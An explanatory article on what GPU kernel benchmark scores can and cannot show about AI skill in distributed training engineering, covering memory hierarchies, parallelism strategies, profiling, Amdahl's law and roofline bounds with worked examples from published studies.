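# What GPU kernel benchmark scores show about skill in distributed training engineering

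## Two kinds of engineering and the inference from one to the other

Laboratories train large language models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. How much training they get out of their GPUs depends on two kinds of engineering. Kernel engineering is the work of making programs called kernels faster without changing their results. Each kernel runs on one GPU and carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, or a fused group of operations. Training-systems engineering is the work of making a training run on many GPUs fit in memory, run fast, compute the right thing and keep running.

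Almost all benchmarks of how well AI models write GPU code use a single GPU, according to Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026). Anyone who wants to know how good AI models are at running large training jobs therefore has to infer it mostly from kernel scores. How reliable that inference is depends on what writing kernels and running large training jobs have in common.

### One GPU and its memory

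*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a set of compute cores specialized for matrix multiplication and attached to fast memory. The cores are called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). A GPU has several levels of memory, and the levels closest to the arithmetic units are the fastest and smallest.

A GPU runs many small streams of instructions, called threads, in parallel, and each thread has registers that no other thread can access. An SM on NVIDIA's H100 chip has 256 KB of registers to divide among its threads, according to Modular, an AI software company. Shared memory is a scratchpad inside the SM that a block of cooperating threads can use. MLC's *GPU Execution Model* gives its size as up to 228 KB per SM on the B200, a later NVIDIA chip. The entire GPU shares main memory, also called global memory or HBM. An H100 has 80 GB of it, and the *Smol Training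 Playbook Reading Note* (2025) gives its speed as about 3 terabytes per second.

A typical matrix-multiplication kernel copies a tile of each matrix from main memory into shared memory. Its threads load pieces of the tiles into registers, multiply and add them, and write the finished output tile back to main memory. Much of the skill in writing kernels lies in reducing how often they access main memory. For example, one task in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* chains a matrix multiplication, a division, a sum and a scaling. If each operation runs as a separate kernel, it writes its result to main memory and the next one reads it back. The model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one fused kernel that does all four operations without storing the intermediate results in main memory. It ran about three times as fast as the original in PyTorch, the widely used Python framework for neural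 networks.

### Many GPUs and the ways to split a model

Training repeats the same step many times. A forward pass runs a batch of text through the model, a backward pass computes gradients (the direction in which each weight should change), and an optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights. All of this can happen on one GPU if the model is small enough.

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a free online book on distributed training, counts 16 bytes per parameter for the usual setup: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy of the weight, and 8 for the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. At that rate, a dense model of 70 billion parameters, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, needs 1,120 GB, the entire memory of fourteen H100s. Activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass stores for the backward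 pass, need additional memory.

The running example puts this model on 64 H100s in 8 nodes. A node is one server, here with 8 GPUs and fast links between them; traffic from one node to another crosses a slower network. The job consists of 64 cooperating processes, one per GPU, and each process is a rank. Ranks exchange most of their data through collectives, communication operations in which a group of ranks all take part:

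- In an all-reduce, every rank contributes an array of numbers and every rank receives the sum.
- In an all-gather, every rank contributes one slice and receives all the slices.
- In a reduce-scatter, every rank contributes an array and receives one slice of the sum.

An all-reduce cannot finish until the last rank has contributed, so a single slow rank, a straggler, makes the others wait.

Data parallelism is the simplest way to use many GPUs. Each rank or group of ranks has its own copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, and an all-reduce averages the gradients so that the copies stay identical. This speeds up training but saves no memory, since every copy still needs its 1,120 GB. Sharding removes this duplication. With ZeRO (the Zero Redundancy Optimizer), each data-parallel rank stores only a slice of the optimizer state; later stages also slice the gradients, and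 then the weights. PyTorch's version of the full scheme is fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which ranks all-gather each layer's weights shortly before computing with them and discard them right after. This increases traffic between GPUs, which Hugging Face puts at three times the model's size per step, compared with two times for plain data parallelism.

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across ranks. Each rank multiplies by its own part, and the group combines the partial results with collectives inside every layer. These collectives are so frequent that engineers usually keep a tensor-parallel group within one node. Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive blocks of layers, called stages, to different ranks, so only the activations at stage boundaries have to travel. This requires much less communication, but later stages sit idle until work reaches them. Engineers split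 the batch into micro-batches to shorten the idle time.

Two further methods suit particular models. Context parallelism splits a long sequence of tokens among ranks, which must then exchange data during attention, the operation that combines information across tokens. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Different ranks hold different experts, so tokens are sent to the ranks that hold their experts and the results are sent back. The 70-billion-parameter example is dense, so expert parallelism does not apply to it.

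NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of benchmark results from 2026, lists almost exactly this job, with Meta's Llama 3 70B training on 64 H100s using 4-way tensor parallelism and 8 pipeline stages. One copy of the model occupies 4 × 8 = 32 GPUs, so there are two data-parallel copies. Each step processes 256 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. At the measured 1,639 tokens per second per GPU, a step takes 20 seconds, and a trillion tokens would take about 110 days and nearly half a million steps. NVIDIA used 8-bit arithmetic for this run, so the count of 16 bytes per parameter is only a guide to its memory use. A training recipe is a set of choices like this one: how to split the model, what to recompute or offload, and which kernels and overlaps to use.

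A 64-GPU job is small by the standards of frontier laboratories. NVIDIA reports that training Llama 3 70B from scratch took 6.4 million H100 GPU-hours, which would take more than 11 years on 64 GPUs. The example is closer to further training of an existing model, but it still requires most of the techniques above.

### What each kind of engineer produces

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a fairly representative kernel benchmark. The model receives a short PyTorch program and the exact shapes of its input arrays, and returns a replacement program, in which it may rewrite any of the operations and use any GPU programming language. A script runs both programs on five random inputs, checks that their outputs agree to within a tolerance of 0.01, and times them. The main metric, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the new program is correct and more than *p* times as fast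 as the original. fast_0 is therefore the share of tasks with a correct program, and fast_1 is the share where that program is also faster than the original. The 250 tasks cover only the forward pass: 100 have a single operation, 100 have a short sequence of operations that the model can fuse, and 50 have a whole network, mostly of modest size.

A training-systems engineer also produces a recipe, but someone then has to get it running and keep it running. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, divides the subject into these two tasks. It allots about half an hour to starting a run (data preparation, software environments, parallelism) and about an hour to keeping it running. The second part covers failures, automatic restarts and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the training state from which a run can resume, along with some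 material on batch sizes and optimizers. Kernels do not appear on the lecture's roadmap. That may reflect the audience more than the field, since supercomputer users mostly take their kernels from libraries, while a frontier laboratory writes some of its own.

Anthropic's job advertisement *Performance Engineer, GPU* (2025, updated August 2026) covers both kinds of engineering. The sample projects include custom kernels for new number formats and kernel fusion to save memory bandwidth, as well as communication strategies for multi-node clusters and resilient systems for very large training runs. Anthropic lists CUDA and Triton, two languages for writing kernels, alongside collective communication, model parallelism and fault tolerance among the experience that strong candidates may have.

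The other advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, is for the team that trains the company's production models. The engineer debugs problems ranging from hardware errors and networking to training behavior, works to reduce step time and increase uptime, builds monitoring, and goes on call during launches. Anthropic calls the work "highly operational". The listed duties include performance optimization, but there is no mention of kernels or CUDA.

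The two kinds of work therefore overlap, but unevenly. Anthropic would like its kernel specialists to know about clusters but does not ask its pretraining engineers to have written kernels. OpenAI draws similar distinctions. Its *Software Engineer, Kernel Performance & AI Tooling* optimizes production kernels, partly by running AI-assisted search loops. Its *Training Performance Engineer* profiles entire runs across computation, communication and storage; kernel efficiency is part of one of the job's seven duties, and CUDA is "a plus". Its *Software Engineer, Platform Systems* builds tools that detect failures and find slow or faulty nodes, work that has no counterpart in a single-GPU kernel task. Because job advertisements describe what employers hope to find, they are decent evidence of which skills employers group together but weak evidence of how engineers spend their time.

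### Why the inference is tempting, and what it assumes

Good kernels reduce the cost of AI but can take years to arrive. FlashAttention, now a standard kernel for attention, came out five years after the Transformer architecture it speeds up. Ouyang and colleagues note that moving it to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, took another two years. In February 2025, the evaluation organization METR called kernel writing "one concrete bottleneck in AI development" in its report *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, and roughly estimated that optimized kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

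Kernel tasks are also convenient to test. Each fits in one file, runs on one GPU, and is scored by a script. METR's whole project took about four engineer-weeks. To test an AI agent on the running example, an evaluator would need 64 H100s, perhaps for days, and would have to stage a failure that can be scored fairly.

METR was careful about how far its results reached. It noted that the tasks ran on one GPU, with fixed input shapes, and covered inference (running a finished model) but not training. It also wrote that the results did not directly imply that language models could automate the work of human kernel engineers. Someone who goes from a kernel score to training-systems engineering is making a bigger jump than the one METR declined to make, and needs three premises:

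1. The score measures kernel skill.
2. Kernel skill makes up much of training-systems work.
3. The other skills that the work requires rise together with kernel skill.

A benchmark score may reflect more than kernel skill. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which scales each row. Several models wrote code that ran more than 12 times as fast as the reference because it scaled the rows directly instead of building the diagonal matrix. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab rightly counts this as a legitimate optimization, but it requires algebra and little knowledge of GPUs.

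Figures in the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* suggest that kernel skill covers only part of distributed training engineering. Kernels for dense matrix multiplication reached 72–77% of the H100's peak arithmetic rate, while model FLOPs utilization (MFU) for whole training runs is typically around 30%. MFU is the share of the GPUs' peak arithmetic rate that goes into the computation the model requires. The note attributes the gap to communication and to operations other than matrix multiplication. Those operations are also kernels, so kernel engineers could narrow the gap by speeding them up. Kernel skill does not cover communication or the time a run loses to crashes, which MFU measured on a healthy run leaves out.

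The premise that the skills rise together is appealing largely because of how people acquire them. A human engineer who writes excellent kernels has probably worked at a company with large clusters, debugged jobs with colleagues, and learned a good deal about networks and failures. An AI model may have learned one skill without the others. It learns from available text and from tasks its developers can score automatically. Kernel writing suits automatic scoring, which is why the Stanford lab recommends it for reinforcement learning. When METR fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 good kernel solutions, the model nearly caught up with the stronger o3-mini on a set of harder kernel tasks, though the sample was small. METR did not test whether the training helped with anything else, but it is unlikely to have taught GPT-4o to find a faulty node.

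Knowledge about clusters is harder to find publicly. Hugging Face describes the know-how for coordinating GPUs as scattered across disconnected papers and often private code. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), published accounts of training also tend to leave out problems such as late-night debugging of data loaders, sudden spikes in the loss and the kind of subtle tensor parallelism bug that the company had in its own training. Together AI's June 2026 results are consistent with this scarcity. On 87 tasks that required kernels spanning several GPUs in one node, the best model solved fewer than a third at the first attempt. The successes clustered in patterns that are common in open-source code, and the stronger models often wrote kernels that compiled but returned wrong results.

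Better general reasoning and coding should still help with both GPU kernel writing and distributed training, so a newer model may well improve at both. But that isn't enough to infer skill in distributed training from kernel scores, because a model can improve at both and remain far worse at one than the other.

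## Finding the bottleneck: profiling a kernel and profiling a training step

Engineers use much the same loop to speed up a single kernel and a 64-GPU training job. They measure where the time goes, identify the bottleneck (the part that limits the speed), predict how much one change should gain, make that change and measure again. Predicting the gain lets them check the diagnosis. If a change that should have saved 20% saves nothing, the bottleneck is probably somewhere else. They make one change at a time so they can tell what effect each one had.

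### Profiling one kernel

On NVIDIA GPUs, the usual profiler for a single kernel is Nsight Compute. It runs the kernel and reads counters built into the chip. Three of its measurements are especially useful for a first diagnosis:

- Memory throughput is the number of bytes per second that the kernel moves to and from main memory, often given as a percentage of the chip's peak.
- Occupancy is the share of an SM's thread slots that are in use. With more threads available, the SM can switch to others while some wait for data.
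- Stall reasons show what threads were waiting for when they could not continue, such as data from main memory or other threads in their block.

A kernel that moves 3 GB in 2 milliseconds on an H100 is running at 1.5 TB/s, about half of what the memory can deliver. If occupancy is low and most stalls are waits for main memory, too few threads are probably requesting data at once. The engineer might reduce the registers each thread uses so that more threads fit, which could at most roughly double the speed. If the kernel were already moving 3 TB/s, extra threads would not help, and the engineer would have to reduce the bytes it moves, for example by fusing it with the kernel before it.

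Even on one GPU, the speedup depends on which part of the code the engineer tries to improve. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 twice, with different search methods, on a KernelBench task with a matrix multiplication and four quicker operations. PyTorch took 8.23 milliseconds. In one run, the model left the multiplication to PyTorch and fused only the other four operations, which cut the time to 8.01 milliseconds. In the other run, it also rewrote the multiplication, which cut the time to 1.42 milliseconds.

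### Profiling a training step

A profile of a training step is a timeline for each rank that shows what its GPU was running at each moment. PyTorch's built-in profiler and NVIDIA's Nsight Systems both produce such timelines. The time falls roughly into four categories:

- Compute is time in kernels that do the model's arithmetic. Faster kernels reduce it, and so does recomputing fewer activations.
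- Communication is time in collectives or in transfers between pipeline stages. Splitting the model differently may reduce it.
- Host work is time when the GPU waits for its server's CPU, which loads data, runs the Python program and launches kernels.
- Idle time is when the GPU has nothing to do, often because an earlier or later pipeline stage has not finished.

CPU work is easy to mistake for a slow kernel. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng et al., 2026) describes a training job at Tencent in which the backward pass for one micro-batch took 6.3 seconds, when most took 95 to 160 milliseconds. The timeline showed very few kernel launches in that period because the CPU was compiling a FlashAttention kernel for a new input shape. The engineers fixed this by saving compiled kernels to disk and compiling kernels for the expected shapes before training started.

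AI agents can already run the whole loop on real training jobs. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which a coding agent tunes training recipes without supervision. The agent's instructions require it to state, before each launch, the bottleneck it expects to shrink, the mechanism and the expected gain. It then changes one setting or one group of interdependent parallelism settings. When the bottleneck is unclear, the agent profiles one rank per pipeline stage, and an ordinary script divides each stage's time into the four categories.

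One job was close to the running example. It trained Llama 3.1 70B on 64 H100s, with 16-bit arithmetic and about 1.05 million tokens per step. NVIDIA's published recipe processed 801 tokens per second per GPU on Amazon's cluster, so a step took 20.4 seconds. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, turned off context parallelism and switched to a newer attention kernel, FlashAttention-3. Step time fell to 16.2 seconds, a 26% gain in throughput.

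Compute then took 98.5% of the step, but MFU was only 46%, so most of the remaining gain must come from better kernels or less recomputation. Kernel skill would be valuable here, although the agent had chosen an existing kernel through a setting and had not needed to write one to get this far.

It is less clear how much the profiles contributed, because on two smaller jobs the agent's gains were lower without logs and profiles, but not significantly lower. An earlier system, *ASAP* (2025), automates a smaller part of the loop. Its agents read profiler data from a training job, identify a compute, memory or communication bottleneck, and propose a new way to shard the model for an engineer to try.

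### Amdahl's law and the choice of target

In a kernel benchmark, someone has already chosen which operation to speed up. In a training step, the engineer chooses among many, and Amdahl's law gives a quick estimate of what each could gain. If a part takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 10% of a step gives 1 / (0.9 + 0.05) = 1.053, a gain of about 5%. In the 20.4-second step above, that would save one second. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the gain would be only 11%. An engineer could get the same 11% by making kernels that take 60% of the step just 1.2 times as fast.

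The law assumes that the parts run one after another, but in training they often overlap because engineers schedule communication during computation. Suppose a layer computes for 10 milliseconds while 9 milliseconds of communication run alongside. Doubling the speed of the computation saves 1 millisecond instead of 5, since the communication still takes 9. Speeding up an operation shortens the step only if the operation is on the critical path, the longest chain of operations that have to wait for each other. The law therefore usually gives an upper limit on the gain for a training step.

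Fan and colleagues saw this kind of overlap mislead their agent when it was tuning a training job for GLM-4.5, a mixture-of-experts model, on 128 B200s. The agent first moved the exchange of tokens between experts onto the faster links inside each node. This made no measurable difference, so it concluded that expert placement did not matter. It then turned off tensor parallelism, which made the step much faster. When it later tried a layout that sent the expert traffic across nodes again, the job ran about 38% slower. The agent worked out that the original step had been slow enough to hide the time this traffic took, and it changed its conclusion. The best settings for a training job depend on each other in this way, so an engineer may have to repeat old measurements after each large improvement.

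### What happens to kernel speedups in whole models

Several groups have put AI-written kernels into complete models to see how much of the speedup remains. Most of their tests measured inference, often on a single GPU, and none used a training cluster. The results show how well kernel scores predict the speed of a whole model, but they are only partial evidence of how well those scores predict performance on a large training job.

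In *Kernel Forge*, Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) recorded which PyTorch operators four models used during inference and had Claude Opus 4.7 write replacements. They report the speedup of each operator and its share of the recorded operator time. The last column of this table applies Amdahl's law to some of their successes.

| Model | Operator | Share of operator time | Speedup | Gain over all recorded operators |
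|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | softmax | 5.93% | 2.83× | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50 | tensor addition | 13.71% | 1.26× | 2.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | softmax | 0.19% | 1.54× | 0.07% |
| ResNet-50 | adaptive average pooling | 0.12% | 1.52× | 0.04% |

In Gemma, linear layers took 90% of the time, and the best replacement for them ran at a quarter of PyTorch's speed, so the system kept PyTorch's version. A 5% improvement to the linear layers would have saved more time than the 2.83-fold speedup of softmax did. The pattern was similar in the other models, probably because NVIDIA and others have already put most of their effort into the operators that take the most time. The AI-written kernels beat PyTorch on one in nine of the operators that it takes from vendor libraries, compared with 13 of the 24 others.

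A speedup can also disappear when a kernel moves into a model. Zeng and colleagues describe a convolution kernel that was faster than the original in isolation but made the whole model slower. The isolated test used fresh inputs that the GPU had to read from main memory. Inside the model, the previous layer had just produced the inputs, so they were still in the GPU's cache, and the new kernel's way of reading memory lost its advantage. Applying Amdahl's law to the isolated speedup would not have predicted the slowdown, because that speedup did not hold inside the model.

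Zeng and colleagues' system first profiles the whole model, then chooses targets by their share of the measured time and keeps a kernel only if it makes the whole model faster. Over ten language-model workloads, the average speedup over PyTorch's basic mode, which runs operations one at a time, was 3.9 times on A100 GPUs and 7.0 times on H100s. The largest gains were on models that are especially slow in that mode. The system's attention kernels were much closer in speed to expert-written ones, which were still faster in some cases. Because a fixed formula chose the targets, the results don't show whether the language model would have chosen well by itself.

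*FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive of these tests. It divides 47 model architectures, from language models to robotics, into 384 tasks at four levels: single operations, fused operations, whole layers and full models. The baselines are kernels used in production software, which are harder to beat than the plain PyTorch programs in KernelBench. The higher levels import code from the lower ones, so the researchers could also test whether an agent's kernels worked together.

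Five agents spent about 6,900 hours in total writing kernels for 133 operators from 11 of the models, on B200 GPUs. Four of the agents reached average speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times over the production kernels, depending on the agent and the level. In whole models, the best average speedup was 1.25 times, and three of the ten sets of kernels (two from each agent) made the models slightly slower on average. The gains were largest where the new kernels took up most of the running time, as Amdahl's law predicts. An image-detection model became up to 2.2 times as fast, while the language models stayed within 6% of their production speed.

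Many of the kernels also failed to work in the models. The researchers tried 110 times to install a complete set of an agent's winning kernels in a model, and only 22 of those attempts (20%) ran correctly without changes. They measured the whole-model speedups after removing the failing kernels. Most failures with a known cause were conflicts with PyTorch's compiler or crashes on input shapes that the kernel tests had not included. In some cases, every kernel passed its own test but the model's output was still wrong. For example, one image generator produced only texture. Of the winning kernels for whole layers, 37% gave wrong results when they ran on top of the same agent's lower-level kernels.

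The ranking of the agents changed too. When kernels were tested in isolation, Claude Code matched or beat KDA, a system that runs the same Claude model through a planning and review process, with an OpenAI model as reviewer. For whole layers, Claude Code's average speedup was 4.74 times and KDA's was 3.05. But in whole models, KDA scored 1.11 and Claude Code 0.35 on a measure that combines speed, correctness and the range of models that work. Their speedups were almost the same, but KDA scored higher because its kernels worked in all 11 models after the removals, while Claude Code's worked in six.

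A benchmark that tests only individual kernels can still weight them by importance. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) weighted 30 operators by their share of GPU time in the company's inference traffic. Five operators carry about 64% of the weight. Each score is the fraction of the hardware's maximum speed that a kernel reaches. Weighting lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.129 to 0.107 and Claude Opus 4.7's from 0.104 to 0.059. Opus did well on operators limited by memory speed but typically reached less than 1% of the maximum on those limited by arithmetic, which take most of the production time. Large matrix multiplications also take much of a training step, so an unweighted average could be misleading there too.

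### Waiting for other ranks

When a GPU in a cluster loses time, the cause is often on another GPU. Zhou and colleagues describe a Tencent job on about 4,000 GPUs, with four pipeline stages, that ran slower than expected. One rank in the last stage typically took 173 milliseconds for a piece of backward computation that took its peers about 92. The earlier stages waited for its gradients, so the delay appeared as idle time on healthy GPUs. Because all ranks synchronize their gradients at the end of the step, their total times were nearly identical, and none of the automatic checks raised an alarm. The engineers found the slow rank by comparing it with others in the same role. After they removed its node, the job ran at the expected speed.

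Communication times can be particularly misleading because a rank's timeline usually shows a collective as running from when that rank is ready until the exchange is complete. Ranks that arrive early therefore show a long collective, and the straggler that delayed them shows a short one. In a Tencent job on about 10,000 GPUs, step time rose from 30 seconds to more than 90. Eight ranks were 5.7 times slower than average in a phase that involved only computation. They delayed other ranks, which then recorded unusually short reduce-scatters because the rest were already waiting when they arrived. A separate monitoring system reported a failed network port on one of the affected nodes, and the operators planned a network repair. The actual fault was slow computation, and replacing the nodes fixed it.

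A single-GPU kernel benchmark has no equivalent of this. In the running example, an engineer who profiled one healthy rank might see long collectives and try to speed up the network when the problem was a slow GPU elsewhere. Fan and colleagues' method of tracing one rank per pipeline stage would cover 8 of the 64 ranks. It should reveal a stage with too much work but could miss a single slow GPU.

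### Noise and the cost of measuring

An engineer can rerun a kernel many times on the same GPU within seconds, but a training job may get different nodes each time it starts, and its speed varies with them. For their main comparisons, Fan and colleagues ran each starting recipe at least five times on different sets of nodes. They generally counted a gain only if it exceeded 3%, or 3.9% for one model whose speed varied more. By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 5% of the step makes the step 2.6% faster, which is too small to distinguish from noise under this rule. An engineer would have to time that kernel separately and calculate its effect on the step. Speed can vary even more between clusters. NVIDIA's 70B recipe ran about 8% slower on Amazon's cluster than NVIDIA had reported, with the same recipe and software.

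Profiling also slows the job down. When Zhou and colleagues left PyTorch's profiler on throughout training, steps took 20–44% longer and produced about 49 MB of data per rank, which would be 3 GB per step for 64 ranks. *Mycroft* (2025) cites traces of more than 100 MB per GPU per step and notes that combining them across machines to find a cause is slow. When Zhou and colleagues left Nsight Systems on, training produced invalid numbers on 8 GPUs and hung on 32. Engineers therefore usually profile only a few steps at a time, which can miss intermittent slowdowns. Tencent's system stays on permanently and adds less than 2% to the step time. It records less than a general profiler does and reduces the kernel timings from 10 MB to 2.7 KB per rank per step before comparing ranks.

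The test runs use the most resources. Tuning the 70B job took 133 GPU-hours, or about two hours on all 64 GPUs. The faster recipe would save that much in about eight hours of training. For GLM-4.5, a single 14-step test of the starting recipe took about 63 GPU-hours, and the agent launched an average of only eight runs per tuning campaign. By contrast, three of the five agents that Oliaro and colleagues tested typically spent 6 to 12 hours on a single operator, and they could compile and time new versions throughout. An agent can get a high kernel score by trying many ideas and keeping the fastest, so the score gives little information about whether it can find the bottleneck in the handful of attempts it gets on a cluster.

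## Predicting speed from hardware limits, on one GPU and on many

An engineer who can make only a few runs on a cluster has to reject most ideas without testing them. The usual tool for this is the roofline, an upper bound on speed set by whichever takes longer, computing or moving data. Kernel engineers apply it to single operations and training engineers to whole training steps, so using it may be the most transferable skill in kernel work.

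### The roofline on one GPU

Suppose a kernel performs *F* floating-point operations (FLOPs) and moves *B* bytes to and from main memory. On a GPU with peak arithmetic rate *P* and memory bandwidth *W*, the arithmetic takes at least *F*/*P* seconds and the data movement at least *B*/*W* seconds. If the two overlap perfectly, the slower one determines the time:

*T* ≥ max(*F*/*P*, *B*/*W*)

The highest speed the kernel can reach is therefore

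*F*/*T* ≤ min(*P*, *I* × *W*), where *I* = *F*/*B*

The arithmetic intensity, *I*, is the number of operations per byte moved. Memory bandwidth, *W*, limits the speed when intensity is low, and the arithmetic rate, *P*, limits it when intensity is high. The two limits meet at the balance point, *P*/*W*. *Hardware Assumptions and Units* gives the H100 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in bf16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so its balance point is about 295 operations per byte.

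Adding two bf16 arrays takes one operation for every 6 bytes, since the GPU reads two 2-byte numbers and writes one. An H100 can't do this faster than 0.56 TFLOP/s, less than 0.1% of its peak. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations. If the GPU reads each input once and writes the output once, it moves 6*n*² bytes, so the intensity is 2*n*³/6*n*² = *n*/3. The intensity passes 295 at *n* ≈ 886. For *n* = 512, memory limits the speed to 58% of the peak. For *n* = 8,192, the arithmetic takes at least 1.11 milliseconds and the data movement only 0.12. The real time will be somewhat longer, since H100s usually reach only 80–85% of their stated peak, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online book *How To Scale Your Model*.

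In training, one of the two matrices usually holds weights and the other has a row for each token. If there are far fewer tokens than the weight matrix has rows or columns, the intensity roughly equals the number of tokens. About 300 tokens are then enough for arithmetic to be the limit, and a single sequence in the running example has 8,192.

These estimates require the engineer to know how many bytes the kernel moves. ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course from Argonne National Laboratory, warns that traffic to main memory can differ greatly from the number of bytes a program requests, because caches serve some of the requests.

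### Adding the links between GPUs

A job on several GPUs needs another term, *B*′/*W*′, for the bytes it sends over a link and the bandwidth of that link:

*T* ≥ max(*F*/*P*, *B*/*W*, *B*′/*W*′)

Each link has its own balance point. NVLink, which connects the GPUs in a node, is often listed at 900 GB/s, but this counts both directions. *GPUs for LLMs*, a set of notes on the same online book, uses 450 GB/s within a node and 400 GB/s between nodes. The eight GPUs in a node share the 400 GB/s, so each gets 50 GB/s.

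| Path from one H100 | Bandwidth | Balance point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
| NVLink within the node | 450 GB/s | about 2,200 |
| Network between nodes | 50 GB/s | about 19,800 |

How To Scale Your Model works through a matrix multiplication split across two chips, and the same method works for H100s. Suppose two GPUs multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices. Each GPU takes half the columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second, and computes a partial result as large as the full output, 134 MB. The GPUs then send each other their partial results, and each adds the two together. The arithmetic takes 0.56 milliseconds per GPU, half the time one GPU would need alone. The exchange takes 0.30 milliseconds over NVLink but 2.7 milliseconds between nodes, so splitting the work between nodes would be slower than doing it all on one GPU.

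In general, this split is limited by arithmetic only if half the inner dimension (the one the GPUs divide) exceeds the link's balance point, so the inner dimension must be at least about 4,400 within a node and 39,600 between nodes. The number of tokens doesn't matter, because arithmetic and traffic both grow in proportion to it. The large multiplications in Llama 3 70B have inner dimensions of 8,192 and 28,672. Both are large enough for NVLink but too small for the network, which is another reason to keep tensor parallelism inside a node.

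The same arithmetic gives a lower bound for a whole training step. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. For the job that Fan and colleagues tuned, with 70 billion parameters and 1.05 million tokens per step, 64 H100s at peak speed would need 7.0 seconds per step, while the tuned step took 16.2 seconds.

Bounds can also rule out optimizations. In NVIDIA's layout of the running example, each GPU holds gradients for 1/32 of the model, or 4.4 GB at 2 bytes per gradient. Even if the two copies of the model were on different nodes, each GPU would spend about 0.09 seconds sending data to average the gradients. That is less than 1% of the 20-second step, so speeding up this exchange is not worth an engineer's time.

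Communication between GPUs is becoming harder to hide behind computation because links have sped up less than arithmetic. According to Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025), arithmetic became 7.2 times as fast from NVIDIA's A100 to its B200 and memory 5.1 times as fast, but links within a node became only 3 times as fast and links between nodes only 2 times. The balance point therefore rose by a factor of 1.4 for main memory and 3.6 for the network between nodes. A way of splitting a model across GPUs that worked well on A100s may be limited by communication on B200s.

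### The cost of a message

The roofline includes bandwidths but no latencies, as Modal, a cloud computing company, points out in its GPU glossary. For communication, engineers usually add a fixed delay to each message:

*T*(*m*) = *α* + *m*/*W*

*m* is the size of the message in bytes, and *α* is the time that even an empty message takes. With a delay of 10 microseconds on a 50 GB/s link, a single 100 MB message takes 2.01 milliseconds. If the sender splits it into 1,000 messages and sends them one after another, they take 12 milliseconds, because the delay occurs 1,000 times. Delay is half the total time when *m* = *αW*, which is 500 KB in this example. Engineers therefore combine small gradients into larger messages, but not into one huge message, because sending could then start only after the last gradient was ready.

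The quantity *αW* matters inside a GPU too. If a request to main memory takes 0.6 microseconds, the GPU needs about 2 MB of requests in progress to use the full 3.35 TB/s. This is why low occupancy can slow a kernel down. A kernel engineer who understands occupancy already knows the principle behind combining messages.

Latency probably explains some of the large gaps between measured speeds and rooflines for small multi-GPU operations. Together AI tested an AI-written kernel that combined a matrix multiplication with an all-gather. It took 88 microseconds, compared with 321 for the PyTorch version, but the roofline was 5. A few fixed delays could take longer than 5 microseconds, which would put the roofline out of reach.

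### What carries over and what needs new terms

On one GPU or many, the bound is a maximum of simple ratios, so only a change to the largest ratio can lower it. Bigger pieces of work also usually need less traffic per operation. But on many GPUs, the actual time depends much more on overlap, waiting and contention.

If communication and computation overlap fully, the job takes as long as the slower of the two. If they don't overlap at all, it takes the sum of their times, which is at most twice as long. In the two-GPU multiplication over NVLink, these limits are 0.56 and 0.85 milliseconds, so a second GPU makes the job between 1.3 and 2 times as fast. Within one GPU, the hardware helps by running some threads while others wait for data, but between GPUs the engineer has to arrange the overlap. For example, the GPUs could compute the output in four parts and send each part while computing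 the next. Only the last transfer would then add to the computation time, for a total of about 0.63 milliseconds.

SMs within a single GPU also wait for each other, on a small scale. An H100 has 132 SMs, so a kernel with 133 equal tiles takes as long as one with 264 if each SM handles one tile at a time. In a training job, GPUs wait for much larger pieces of work. With eight pipeline stages and 128 micro-batches, the simplest schedule leaves each GPU idle for 7/135 of the time, or about 5%, even if every GPU runs at full speed. Stragglers add to this idle time, and an engineer can't calculate their effect from hardware specifications.

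Contention means that an operation gets less than the full bandwidth because others use the same link. The competing traffic may come from other jobs or from another collective in the same job, and how much it interferes depends on the wiring. Communication can also slow down computation, because some ways of sending data use SMs and memory bandwidth. *ParallelKittens* (Sul, Arora and colleagues, 2026) lists three choices that affect the speed of multi-GPU kernels but are not included in the basic roofline: the transfer mechanism (a factor of 7), the scheduling of the overlap (a factor of 4), and overheads in the design (a factor of 1.8).

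### Tiling and sharding

Tiling a matrix multiplication within a GPU and sharding it across GPUs both reduce traffic on a slow path, and the calculation is nearly the same for both.

In tiling, a block of threads computes an output tile of *b* × *b* numbers. At each step, it copies a slice of *b* × *k* numbers from each input into fast memory, which moves 4*bk* bytes in bf16. It then performs 2*b*²*k* operations on them, so the intensity is *b*/2 operations per byte.

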